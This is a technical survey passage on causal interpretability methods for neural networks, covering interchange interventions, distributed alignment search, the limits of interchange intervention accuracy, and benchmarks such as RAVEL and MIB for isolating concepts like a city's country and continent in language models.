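In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran one of the first experiments to use both methods on the same network. They fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Their high-level model finds the relation between the two differing words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

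Probes accurately read the relation between words from 34 of 36 places in BERT, each place being the activation of one of three tokens in one of 12 layers. Control probes with random labels did much worse. Judging by the probes alone, BERT could have been using the relation from almost any of these places.

They first tried a random sample of swaps at all 36 places and chose the most promising place, which was in the third layer at the differing word in the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million interchange interventions there, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples. They searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, even one group larger than 20 would be extremely unlikely. The interventions confirmed that BERT used the relation at this place, but only for small parts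 of the dataset.

Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT partially implements the high-level model. Their measure is strict. One failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group, so small groups do not mean that most swaps failed. They also tested only one place in full, and BERT may use different places for different inputs. The 2021 study tested more places in a BERT trained on a harder entailment task, with 1,000 examples and a million ordered pairs at each place. Probes again succeeded almost everywhere for the relation between the sentences' object phrases, but swaps found only a few places where that information affected the answer.

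Both studies copied a token's whole activation at one layer. A swap could therefore fail because the activation also carried other information, such as which words the sentence contained.

### Distributed alignment search

Copying individual numbers instead of whole activations doesn't solve this problem, because a network may spread one variable over many numbers and store several variables in the same ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

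h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h₁ stood for x₁, copying it from the source should change the output to "true". But this only raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, so the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false".

The two numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives the coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. If we copy y₁ from the source and then reapply the rotation, the activation becomes (0.60, 1.28). Its sum is 1.88, so the output is "true", as the high-level model predicts.

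Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level variable, a layer and token position, and a number of dimensions k.
2. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the base activation h_b and the source activation h_s into new coordinates.
3. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the result is rotated back. If A contains the first k rows of R, the new activation is h′ = h_b + AᵀA(h_s − h_b).
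4. The network finishes its run from h′. The loss is −log p(y*), where p(y*) is the probability it gives to y*, the answer that the high-level model predicts after the same swap.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the average loss over many pairs, while the network stays frozen.

To align several variables, the researcher gives each one its own block of coordinates and its own source. An alignment map can also be a learned nonlinear function, as in *Parasite Features* (2026), but Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence.

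In step 4, DAS needs a high-level model detailed enough to produce an answer for every pair. Muratore and Mathis's method requires the researcher to specify only the possible answers and how a swap should change them. The frozen network's own answers provide the training targets. On a standard set of tasks, the method worked about as well as ordinary training with the same amount of data.

The result also depends on k, the number of dimensions swapped. If k is too small, the swap leaves part of the variable unchanged in the base, and if it is too large, the swap can carry other variables along. In the addition example, copying the entire activation would give the source's total, 10. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires researchers to search for k by hand, though a variant called boundless DAS learns it during training.

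A small k can also make a variable appear to be missing. Wu and colleagues used DAS with k = 1 to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Sarah walked because". Linear probes were 100% accurate at almost every layer and token position, but DAS found gender at far fewer of them. This suggests that the probes often read gender information that the model did not use to predict the pronoun, though in some places gender may have affected the pronoun through more than one dimension.

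### What DAS found in two networks

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z. It must decide whether the two pairs match in the sense that w = x and y = z are both true or both false. They compared several high-level models by their IIA in the first layer, which had 16 numbers:

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS, across three subspace sizes | Search over groups of neurons |
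|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.85–0.90 | 0.64 |
| Which object w is | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is about 0.50. A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the high scores in the second row are consistent with the first. The third model fails, although it too gives the right answer for every input. In the second layer, the IIA for both equalities was only 0.51–0.57, perhaps because the network had already combined them. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. DAS could also raise IIA in untrained networks with very large hidden layers.

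They then tested whether the part for "w = x" could be split, as in the addition example, by training a second rotation to find the identity of w within it. This rotation's IIA was only 0.50–0.51, so the network seemed to have computed the equality without keeping the identity of w in that part.

The result was different for BERT on the 2020 entailment task. In a newly fine-tuned BERT, DAS found a subspace of the ninth layer that matched the word relation with an IIA of 1.00, far better than the partial match from copying whole activations. But swapping the identity of a single word within that subspace also worked, with an IIA of 0.97–0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

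## How far can the causal tests be trusted?

The BERT result shows that an account of the computation can be wrong even when its IIA is perfect. This can happen because IIA doesn't detect the error, or because the alignment map performs computation that the network doesn't.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Because IIA compares only outputs, a wrong graph can get a perfect score. For example, swapping the continent cannot show whether the network derives it from the country or recalls it directly.

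IIA can also miss a wrong rule. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give the example of a system that computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. An incorrect model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so z is still 2x + 3. If we copy m from a source with x = 3, the system's m becomes 6 and the model's becomes 9, but both output 9. The outputs match for every other swap too. Setting m to 6 in both would reveal the error, because the system would output 9 and the model 7. The model is wrong only about the scale of m, which may not matter to someone who just wants to know whether x affects z through m.

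Muratore and Mathis exploit this limitation in their method, programmable semantic interventions, which replaces the high-level model with a list of possible answers and a rule for swaps. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the list is the prompt's four labels, and the rule is that the base takes the source's position. If the source's correct option is fourth, the network should answer the base question with the base's fourth label. Training adjusts a linear subspace until swapping it makes the probabilities of the base's four labels match the frozen network's probabilities for the source's four labels.

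They compared the method with DAS on a public benchmark. These are the IIAs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Random subspace | DAS | Programmable semantic interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, simple questions | 33% (33%) | 77% (91%) | 80% (91%) |
| Position of the correct option, science questions | 33% (33%) | 74% (84%) | 80% (92%) |
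| Carry in two-digit addition | 26% (26%) | 54% (65%) | 52% (64%) |

The published DAS results came from less data and shorter training. When both were matched, the two methods performed about equally well. On RAVEL, a set of facts about entities such as cities, DAS did better for every model and variable tested. Still, a method trained without a graph can score about as well as one trained on a full high-level model, so a high IIA is weak evidence for any particular graph.

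A swap is supposed to test what the network represents, so it helps to train the subspace on the network's own answers when they differ from the task's correct answers. In 111 pairs of science questions, Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping a subspace trained on the network's own answers transferred the incorrect answer in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

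Muratore and Mathis's headline figure of 94.8% measures steering, not IIA. They trained the subspace together with a controller that turns a requested answer into an edit without using a source prompt. With these edits, Gemma-2-2B gave the requested answer on 94.8% of multiple-choice prompts but on only 63.7% of prompts about the carry, where chance is 50%. On the multiple-choice prompts, the same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a subspace found by DAS and 83.9% in one found by principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation without any causal test. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a subspace represents the variable.

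### When the alignment map does the work

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem long before it arose for neural networks. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show how much even a lossless change of variables can do.

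Their example fits the earlier task of deciding whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Suppose a system computes D₁, whether w = x, but also computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects and outputs it. D₁ then has no effect on the output. Now let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be true when D₁ and D₂ agree. B₂ is then true exactly when y = z, and the output is whether B₁ and B₂ agree. In these new variables, whether w = x is a cause of the output.

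This is possible because of how the interventions work. Suppose both equalities hold, so D₁ and D₂ are both true. To make B₁ false without changing B₂, we must set D₁ to false and then D₂ as well, because B₂ requires them to agree. So the intervention on the "left equality" writes the new answer directly into the output variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the alignment map can be any one-to-one function on each layer's activations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, with an IIA of 1. The proof makes four further assumptions:

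- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers, and enough numbers in each, to give every variable its own place in the right order, with at least one number per layer to spare.

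The proof first recodes each layer so that every coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. Only countably many activations ever occur, so each can have a different real number as its code. The proof then assigns each variable in the algorithm one coordinate, from which the map can look up the variable's value. Without a swap, the map decodes the coordinates back into the original activation, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

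After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs. If their combination matches no activation that the network produces by itself, the map can decode it into any unused activation. The coordinates still determine the value of every variable, and therefore the answer that the algorithm would give, so the map can be defined to decode them into an unused activation that makes the network give this answer. Uncountably many such activations exist, so each combination can have a different one and the map stays one-to-one. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only outputs it.

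This is an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps made from invertible neural networks. On the task with two equalities, IIA dropped in the third layer for linear maps, as in the original DAS experiments, but stayed near-perfect in all three layers for nonlinear maps. Even on networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

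Another experiment used sentences that introduce two people and end just before naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do it.

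In the task with two equalities, the IIA for one hypothesis, the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem covers this case too. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations seem to encode the object's identity.

### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps makes the test somewhat informative again, because a linear map has little capacity to store answers. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored near-perfectly throughout training, even before that. Linear maps came close to that score only in the fully trained model. However, they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

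A linear map can also miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly, such as the color of an Othello disc, but an unrestricted map matches everything. There is no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow in between, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and some of the same checks apply. For example, one can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights and measure the IIA it reaches.

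Another check is to test the map on a different kind of input. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the nonlinear maps' IIA on the test sentences was low. This result fits the defence of causal abstraction by Geiger, Harding and Icard. They accept that loose standards for maps would justify too many claims about what a system represents, and they argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which maps to allow. A map that had only memorised answers would fail by that standard, even if it scored perfectly on familiar inputs.

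### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can mislead in a different way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that swapping a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. To see how it can happen, consider a layer that turns an input x into three numbers,

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), with the output y = 2h₂ + h₃.

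The output normally gets x from h₃. The first number also holds x but affects nothing, and the second affects the output but is always 0.

If a base has x = 1 and a source has x = 5, their activations differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). Swapping along that direction changes the base's activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The same happens for every pair, so the direction has an IIA of 1 for x, although the swap does not change h₃. Swapping h₁ and h₂ separately exposes the problem, because either swap alone leaves the output at 1.

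In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and others, including the developers of DAS, argued that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, whether something is an illusion also depends on the definition of causality.

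The three-number example shows why the definition matters. Let v = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then

y = √2v − √2u + h₃.

In these coordinates v affects the output, and u exactly cancels that effect for ordinary inputs. The definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer h₁ and h₂ to u and v. But someone who wants to know how the network normally gets from x to y has good reason to call the result an illusion, because u and v together contribute nothing unless a researcher intervenes.

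### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Méloux and colleagues compared over thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems with known explanations. The systems included a gas of 128 particles that follows the ideal gas law, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer with weights compiled from a program that ranks numbers. The team also wrote invalid explanations for each system, for instance by reversing a rule. A good measure should give the valid explanation an error near 0 and the invalid ones a clearly higher error.

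Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating the two. Measures that compared outputs, responses to changed inputs, or information in the system's states, including probing accuracy, were less reliable.

Méloux and colleagues also introduce a measure of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It is the average, over random interventions, of

D(H_ν(Y), τ(L_μ(Y))).

Here ν is an intervention on the high-level model H, μ is a matching intervention on the system L, and τ translates the system's states into high-level values. Y is the set of variables to compare, and D measures their difference, for example by squared error. One version of the calculation has four steps:

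1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. For each chosen value, pick a random state of the system that translates into it.
3. With some probability, also add noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.
4. Run both models, translate the system's result, and compute the difference.

The other version starts with a random intervention on the system and translates it upwards. Both versions give H and L matching values, which is how CAE catches the model with m = 3x. They can also use values that no input would produce.

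The third step matters because a system's output may depend on something the explanation leaves out. In one test, y copies m according to the explanation, but y is actually true if m is true or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is true. While a and b are both false, no intervention on m reveals this, but setting a alone to true makes y true even when m is false. An explanation of a neural network usually covers a small part of its activations and so implies that the rest doesn't matter, which would be false if the rest contained a second copy of a concept.

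CAE was the only type of measure to detect the errors in all six small tests designed to fool the others:

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits the backup route through a and b | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong rule for an intermediate variable (m = 3x) | Missed | Detected | Detected |
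| Claims that m affects y when it does not | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong output for a value that inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Claims that m does not affect y when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Two of the IIA results are surprising. Swapping m should expose the last error, because the system's output would change when the explanation predicts no change. But a swap should miss the error in the fifth row, because it copies only values that some input produces. These results probably depend on how Méloux and colleagues added noise and chose which variables to swap.

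About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations. Detecting an error that appears in only a fraction p of interventions takes a number of interventions proportional to 1/p, regardless of the system's size. CAE rises gradually as an explanation becomes less accurate. For the ideal gas law, it rose from 0.02 at low density to about 1 as the particles were packed closer together.

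It is less clear how well CAE would work on a large trained network. The compiled transformer was the only neural network in the benchmark. In most of the ten systems the explanation left nothing out, so the evidence for the third step comes mainly from the first two small tests. The second step needs a set of activations that all share a meaning, such as "Asia", and nobody has such a set for a language model. Noise in everything outside one subspace might also disrupt a network even if the explanation were correct. In the fifth small test, this noise sometimes raised the valid explanation's error. CAE also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass.

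### Finding where an explanation holds

An intermediate IIA could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, take the inputs that the network answers correctly and link two of them if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, whereas the 2020 study of BERT required every pair to succeed. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

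GPT-2 small was first trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where each of the three statements is true half the time. Distributed alignment search (DAS) matched the final answer to an early location in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups. "p and q" was always false in one and always true in the other, which suggests that this location held only r.

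The IIA supports this reading. If the source has r true, swapping r always gives the predicted answer, "true". If the source has r false, the swap gives the predicted answer only when the base and source have the same value of "p and q", which happens 62.5% of the time if p and q are independent. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues observed. Repeating the procedure for "p and q" revealed p as a separate variable. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(p and q) or r" rather than the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

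However, the high IIA within the second group means little. The answer is always "true" when "p and q" is true, so no swap within this group should change the answer. Swapping a part of the activations that the network ignored would give an equally high IIA.

A second task avoids this problem. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten statements about people filling containers with drinks and asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Swaps between different positions should change the answer, so their success is informative. On new inputs, a classifier that used only the position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used SAE features selected a group with an IIA of 98%.

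The third test used RAVEL's facts about cities. A version of DAS trained on several attributes at once found a subspace for language in Llama 3.1 8B, but its IIA was only 14.3%. The largest groups were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% within each. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the same groups would appear if the subspace had no effect on the model's answers.

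## Does training on several concepts at once isolate each one better?

A subspace can pass every swap test for one concept and still encode others. If copying a "language" subspace from Tokyo into Paris also makes a model place Paris in Asia, the subspace encodes more than language. Ordinary DAS, which learns a subspace by training on swaps, doesn't penalize this because its loss covers only questions about the target concept. Multi-task DAS also trains on questions about the other concepts, whose answers should stay the same after a swap.

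*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-task DAS and a dataset for comparing it with other methods. The experiments used Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023 that newer models have long surpassed, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it tests a probe, DAS and multi-task DAS on the same questions.

### The RAVEL test

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. A city's country determines its continent, and its timezone predicts its country without determining it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either of those pairs, but both are numbers.

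To test a proposed continent subspace, a researcher copies it from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap in a run on "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and "Japanese" would mean that the subspace affects language too. Three scores summarise such tests for an attribute A:

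- Cause is the share of questions about A for which the swap produces the source's value.
- Isolate is the share of questions about other attributes for which the base's value survives, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolate.

Suppose language were the only other attribute. If the continent swap succeeded on 80% of continent questions and preserved the answer to 60% of language questions, the Disentangle score would be 70%.

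A subspace that has no effect scores nearly 100% on Isolate and close to zero on Cause. One that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets the opposite scores. Both score about 50% on Disentangle, so only scores well above that are evidence of isolation.

Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities absent from training (the entity split) and on entities from training in new prompts (the context split).

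### How each method finds a subspace

The probe in this comparison is a linear adversarial probe, which looks for the directions whose removal makes an attribute hardest to predict. If the rows of W are perpendicular vectors of length 1, removing them from the activation h leaves f = h − WᵀWh. Training solves

min_θ max_W Σ CE(θᵀf, A_E),

where A_E is the attribute's value for entity E, θ is a linear classifier, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct value a low probability. The classifier tries to predict the attribute from f, while W changes to make it fail. The rows of W then span the attribute's subspace. This training uses labels but never looks at the language model's answers.

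DAS uses those answers. For a base entity E and a source entity E′, it minimises

L_Cause(A) = CE(answer about A after the swap, A_E′).

Multi-task DAS adds a term for every other attribute B:

L(A) = L_Cause(A) + [1/(n − 1)] Σ L_Iso(B), with L_Iso(B) = CE(answer about B after the same swap, B_E),

where n is the number of attributes. For the continent subspace, the first term rewards "Asia" as the continent of Paris, and the others reward "France", "French" and so on.

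Multi-task DAS still learns one subspace per attribute. Nothing in the loss connects the continent subspace with the language subspace, and the two may overlap. The method is joint only in that several concepts supply the training signal for each subspace.

### What the joint loss adds

The Disentangle scores below are the published ones. The other two columns average Huang and colleagues' results over the five types of entity.

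| Method and split | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial probe, new entities | 38.3% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| DAS, new entities | 47.7% | 65.2% | 56.5% |
| Multi-task DAS, new entities | 32.5% | 87.8% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial probe, new contexts | 45.5% | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| DAS, new contexts | 63.5% | 51.1% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS, new contexts | 48.2% | 83.0% | 65.6% |

Replacing the probe with DAS, which adds causal supervision, raised Disentangle by 7.7 points on new entities and 6.4 on new contexts. Multi-task DAS, which adds the other concepts, raised it by a further 3.6 and 8.3 points. Its joint loss raised Isolate by 23 and 32 points but lowered Cause by about 15 on both splits. Ordinary DAS would therefore be better for someone who mainly wanted to change an attribute and cared less about side effects.

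Multi-task DAS also had the advantage of training on both halves of the score, while ordinary DAS trained on only one, so some improvement was to be expected. The improvement carried over to new entities and contexts, which is more informative.

The benefit varied widely between types of entity. Multi-task DAS raised the Disentangle score from 62.1% to 73.4% for new cities but lowered it from 51.8% to 49.5% for new verbs. Neither DAS nor multi-task DAS isolated a verb's past tense. Intervening on the subspace that DAS found changed nearly everything about the verb (Cause 92.0%, Isolate 11.9%), while intervening on the one that multi-task DAS found changed almost nothing (Cause 1.2%, Isolate 88.4%).

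Huang and colleagues also added the joint loss to a method that learns which individual numbers in the activation to swap. This raised the Disentangle score from 52.2% to 53.7% on new entities and from 49.8% to 53.9% on new contexts. Both results are below those of ordinary DAS, which can use any direction, so that flexibility helped more than training on several concepts did.

The gap between the probe and DAS may not come entirely from causal supervision. Linear classifiers scored 0% on the past tenses of new verbs because every verb has its own past tense, and a classifier can't predict a label it has never seen. DAS learns from the model's own output and doesn't need a separate class for each answer. Causal supervision also did not always help. For Nobel laureates in new contexts, the probe scored 60.1% and DAS 46.5%, because the DAS subspaces changed the answers about other attributes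 more than half the time.

### Attributes that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace found for almost any attribute of a city also changed its continent and timezone. Multi-task DAS largely prevented this. It separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Those last two pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried.

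Correlation in the data could explain why country and language are hard to separate, but it doesn't explain latitude and longitude well. The model may use some of the same components to produce both numbers. Whatever the reason, correlations among labels don't reliably predict which concepts will be entangled in a network.

Isolation also depended on the layer. In the early layers, the country subspaces that multi-task DAS found did not work for new cities. The Cause score was fairly high from layer 8 of 32 onward, and the Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Early activations may mainly identify the city, with the model retrieving its attributes later, so the early layers would have no separate country representation to swap. Huang and colleagues examined only the last token of each name, so the attributes could also have been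 separate at other tokens.

### Should changing the country leave the continent alone?

Suppose an intervention changes the country of Paris to Japan. A consistent model should then place Paris in Asia, but RAVEL counts "Asia" as an error and "Europe" as correct. The Isolate score therefore rewards an impossible combination, a Japanese city in Europe.

This makes a low Isolate score ambiguous. The country subspace may also contain the continent, in which case the method has failed to isolate the country. Or the method may have isolated the country correctly, and the score is low because later layers derive the continent from it. A researcher could distinguish these cases by reading the continent immediately after the swap and again in later layers, as in the earlier test of an edge between two concepts.

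The scores for ordinary DAS fit both explanations. On new cities, Isolate was 30.1% for the country subspace and 67.3% for the continent subspace. An arrow from country to continent could produce this difference, because changing the country would change the continent but not the reverse. But the country subspace may instead have contained more information about the city, which the loss did not penalize.

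Multi-task DAS makes an arrow from country to continent harder to find, because its loss penalises any subspace that passes a change of country on to the continent. If the network derives the continent from the country, training would steer away from the variable that affects both answers and might instead find a copy of the country that affects only questions about the country. On new cities, the country subspace it found scored 65.6% on Cause and 82.7% on Isolate. Intervening on this subspace can therefore often change Llama2-7B's answer about the country without changing its other answers, but the model may still have derived the continent from the country in an earlier layer or from another copy.

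Research on knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in a model, offers a contrasting standard. Huang and colleagues point to two benchmarks, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), that account for entailment between attributes. Under that standard, an edit that changed Paris's country to Japan but left its continent as Europe would be incomplete.

Isolation is the appropriate standard for finding where a network stores the country separately from everything else, and propagation for finding what the network infers when the country changes. A test that covered both would have to specify how other attributes should respond to each change. If the country changes, the continent should match the new country, while the language would probably change but need not. Changing Paris's continent to Asia rules out France but doesn't determine a new country, so no single answer is correct.

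### Newer models and methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL in a wider benchmark with newer models. Its high-level model makes the assumption behind isolation explicit by giving each attribute a separate variable, with no arrows between them, and making the answer depend only on the attribute in the question. The model therefore predicts that changing Paris's country leaves its continent as Europe.

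Half the test questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, and the score is the IIA over all of them. These are the best scores at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Whole activation | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Selected SAE features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Programmable semantic interventions | 77% | 63% | 67% |
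| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with a nonlinear step | 89% | 79% | 79% |

Muratore and Mathis measured random subspaces to show how much of each score a method can get without isolating anything. An intervention with no effect is right in the half of the cases where the answer should stay the same, and in any of the other cases where the two cities share the attribute. Random subspaces score 62% on continent, which suggests that about a quarter of the pairs share a continent. The 83% for DAS on continent is 21 points above this baseline, and the 64% on country is only 13 points above the baseline for country.

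Mueller and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the combined score, so its objective was already much like that of multi-task DAS. But the combined score doesn't show the trade-off between Cause and Isolate. A score of 64% could mean that 28% of the intended changes succeeded and no other answers changed, or that every intended change succeeded but only 28% of the other answers stayed the same.

The assumption about arrows could also lower scores by many points. If the questions about other attributes are divided evenly between continent and language, a quarter of the test is about continent. A network that always derived the continent from the country would give the "wrong" answer to these questions whenever the pair had different continents, which is true of about three quarters of pairs. A perfect country subspace would then score only about 81%.

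The largest improvement came from a shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team added a nonlinear function to DAS and raised the score for country by 15 points. A larger version with an extra small network did no better on these attributes. Nonlinear maps can score well even on untrained networks, so the gain is weak evidence that Llama 3.1 represents these attributes separately. Arad and colleagues call for more controls.

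Isolating continent may not require directions learned specifically for it. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divided activations into thousands of regions without labels, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. It used supervision only to select which of these components to swap. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 81.6% on continent, against 81.1% for DAS in the same comparison, and was one to two points behind DAS on country and language. These figures come from MIB's validation data, so such small differences mean little. In Gemma-2-2B, using only the centres worked about as well as using all the components, which suggests that these attributes affect which region an activation falls in.

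Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, went further towards a joint model by making the attributes share parameters. A second network reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the language model's activations. It chooses which tokens to swap and produces a vector v, which reflects a shared subspace with basis R′ into one for that attribute:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv).

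The vectors for latitude and longitude came out very similar, in line with the difficulty of separating the two in Llama2-7B.

This design could have achieved high scores without isolating any attribute. If the second network's input had included which attribute a question was about, the network could have made an effective swap when that attribute was the target and done nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the question from it.

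On the original RAVEL test with Llama 3 8B, the reported average Disentangle score was 84.7% for HyperDAS and 76.0% for multi-task DAS. For cities, HyperDAS raised both halves of the score, Cause from 55.8% to 70.8% and Isolate from 77.9% to 93.9%.

These results came from training a separate HyperDAS for each entity type. Training a single HyperDAS on all 23 attributes lowered the reported average to 80.7%. The score for occupations improved, but the score for cities fell from about 82% to 75%, so adding concepts from other entity types did not generally improve isolation.

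## Do concepts that look separate stay separate when one is changed?

Tense and sentiment do not constrain each other the way country and continent do. Changing a sentence to the past tense can leave it just as positive, so an intervention on one concept should not affect the other.

When concept directions are trained one at a time, changing one concept may also change another. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an example from Erogullari and colleagues, who used photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties appeared almost only in pictures of men, and the directions for the two concepts were nearly parallel. Steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair.

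In that case, the angle between the directions was a warning sign. A multi-concept steering study from December 2025 examined whether steering one concept changes others even when the usual measures suggest they are well separated.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

The researchers wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could set the correlation between two values, and in the main experiments they varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. The earlier collection in which the two labels agree in 90% of texts has a correlation of 0.8.

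They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations:

- The ReLU SAE is the kind described earlier.
- The Top-K SAE keeps only the largest feature values, here 128 of them, and sets the rest to zero.
- SpADE bases each feature's value on the activation's distance from a learned point, so it can capture concepts that no linear boundary separates.
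- The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of activations.

They also tested SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text. The SSAE used the last layer of each model, and their other SAEs used the middle layer.

### Measuring separation without intervening

Their first measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value z_j, they found the feature f̂_j whose activation correlated most strongly with it in the training data. They then measured that feature's correlation with the value on test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated:

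MCC = (1/n) Σ corr_test(f̂_j, z_j).

They averaged over the values of each concept first and then over the concepts.

The uncorrelated test sentences matter because correlated data can hide the mixing of concepts. Suppose a feature adds two concept values, each scaled to have variance 1. If the values have correlation ρ, the feature's correlation with each of them is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 when ρ is 0 but 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, so the mixed feature would look almost perfect for both concepts on correlated data. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove that MCC approaches 1 for linearly mixed features as the correlation becomes extreme.

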